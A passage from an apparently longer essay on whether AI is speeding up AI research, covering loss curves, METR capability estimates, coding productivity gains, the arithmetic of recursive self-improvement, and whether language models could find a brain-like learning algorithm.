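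The record fits this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models still became far more capable, mostly through later training that the loss doesn't measure. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly due to measurement error, but Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI's test used a small amount of text, and the company changed how it divides text into tokens during the period.

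Anthropic's models have also been improving faster. Huxiu reports METR's estimate that their abilities have grown 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. METR considers AI help a likely cause but can't exclude others. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that Anthropic may simply have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, and agents were then too weak to have caused the speed-up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's loss curve, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, so it can't be used to test this explanation.

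Agents have clearly increased how much code researchers produce. Anthropic reported that its staff add eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and a post in METR's *Notes* estimates that this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain is smaller than eightfold because coding is only one part of research. If a researcher spends half the day coding and an agent makes that part eight times faster, the day's work still takes 56% as long as before.

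Recursive self-improvement also requires research to speed up faster than the work gets harder. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. If each improvement is 1.5 times as hard as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If each is three times as hard as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing much of the work. Nobody has measured the difficulty well enough to know which case is closer to the truth.

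### Could language models discover the brain's algorithm?

An LLM-based system might improve itself without learning how the cortex works. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing base models need only further training to become superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could then probably build more capable ones. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in deep learning around 2027, as it did in mathematics.

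Such researchers might also discover a brain-like algorithm, perhaps by reading the neuroscience literature and testing thousands of candidates. Byrnes doubts this in *Foom & Doom 1* and predicts that LLMs will only be tools in the search. Even if they did find the algorithm, he isn't sure he would care, because his concern is what happens once it exists.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis already counts against his prediction. Learning algorithms are also easier to test than many other ideas, since an agent can train a small network and measure how much data it needs. But small tests can mislead, as they did with predictive coding, which fell behind backpropagation in deeper networks.

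Byrnes's own account of development suggests a better reason for doubt. If a brain-like algorithm does worse than an LLM until it is nearly complete, agents that keep only the changes that lower an LLM's loss would discard it and go on improving language models instead. To find one, somebody would have to give the agents a different goal, such as finding an algorithm that learns many unrelated skills from as little experience as a child has, and keep funding the search while the results looked poor.
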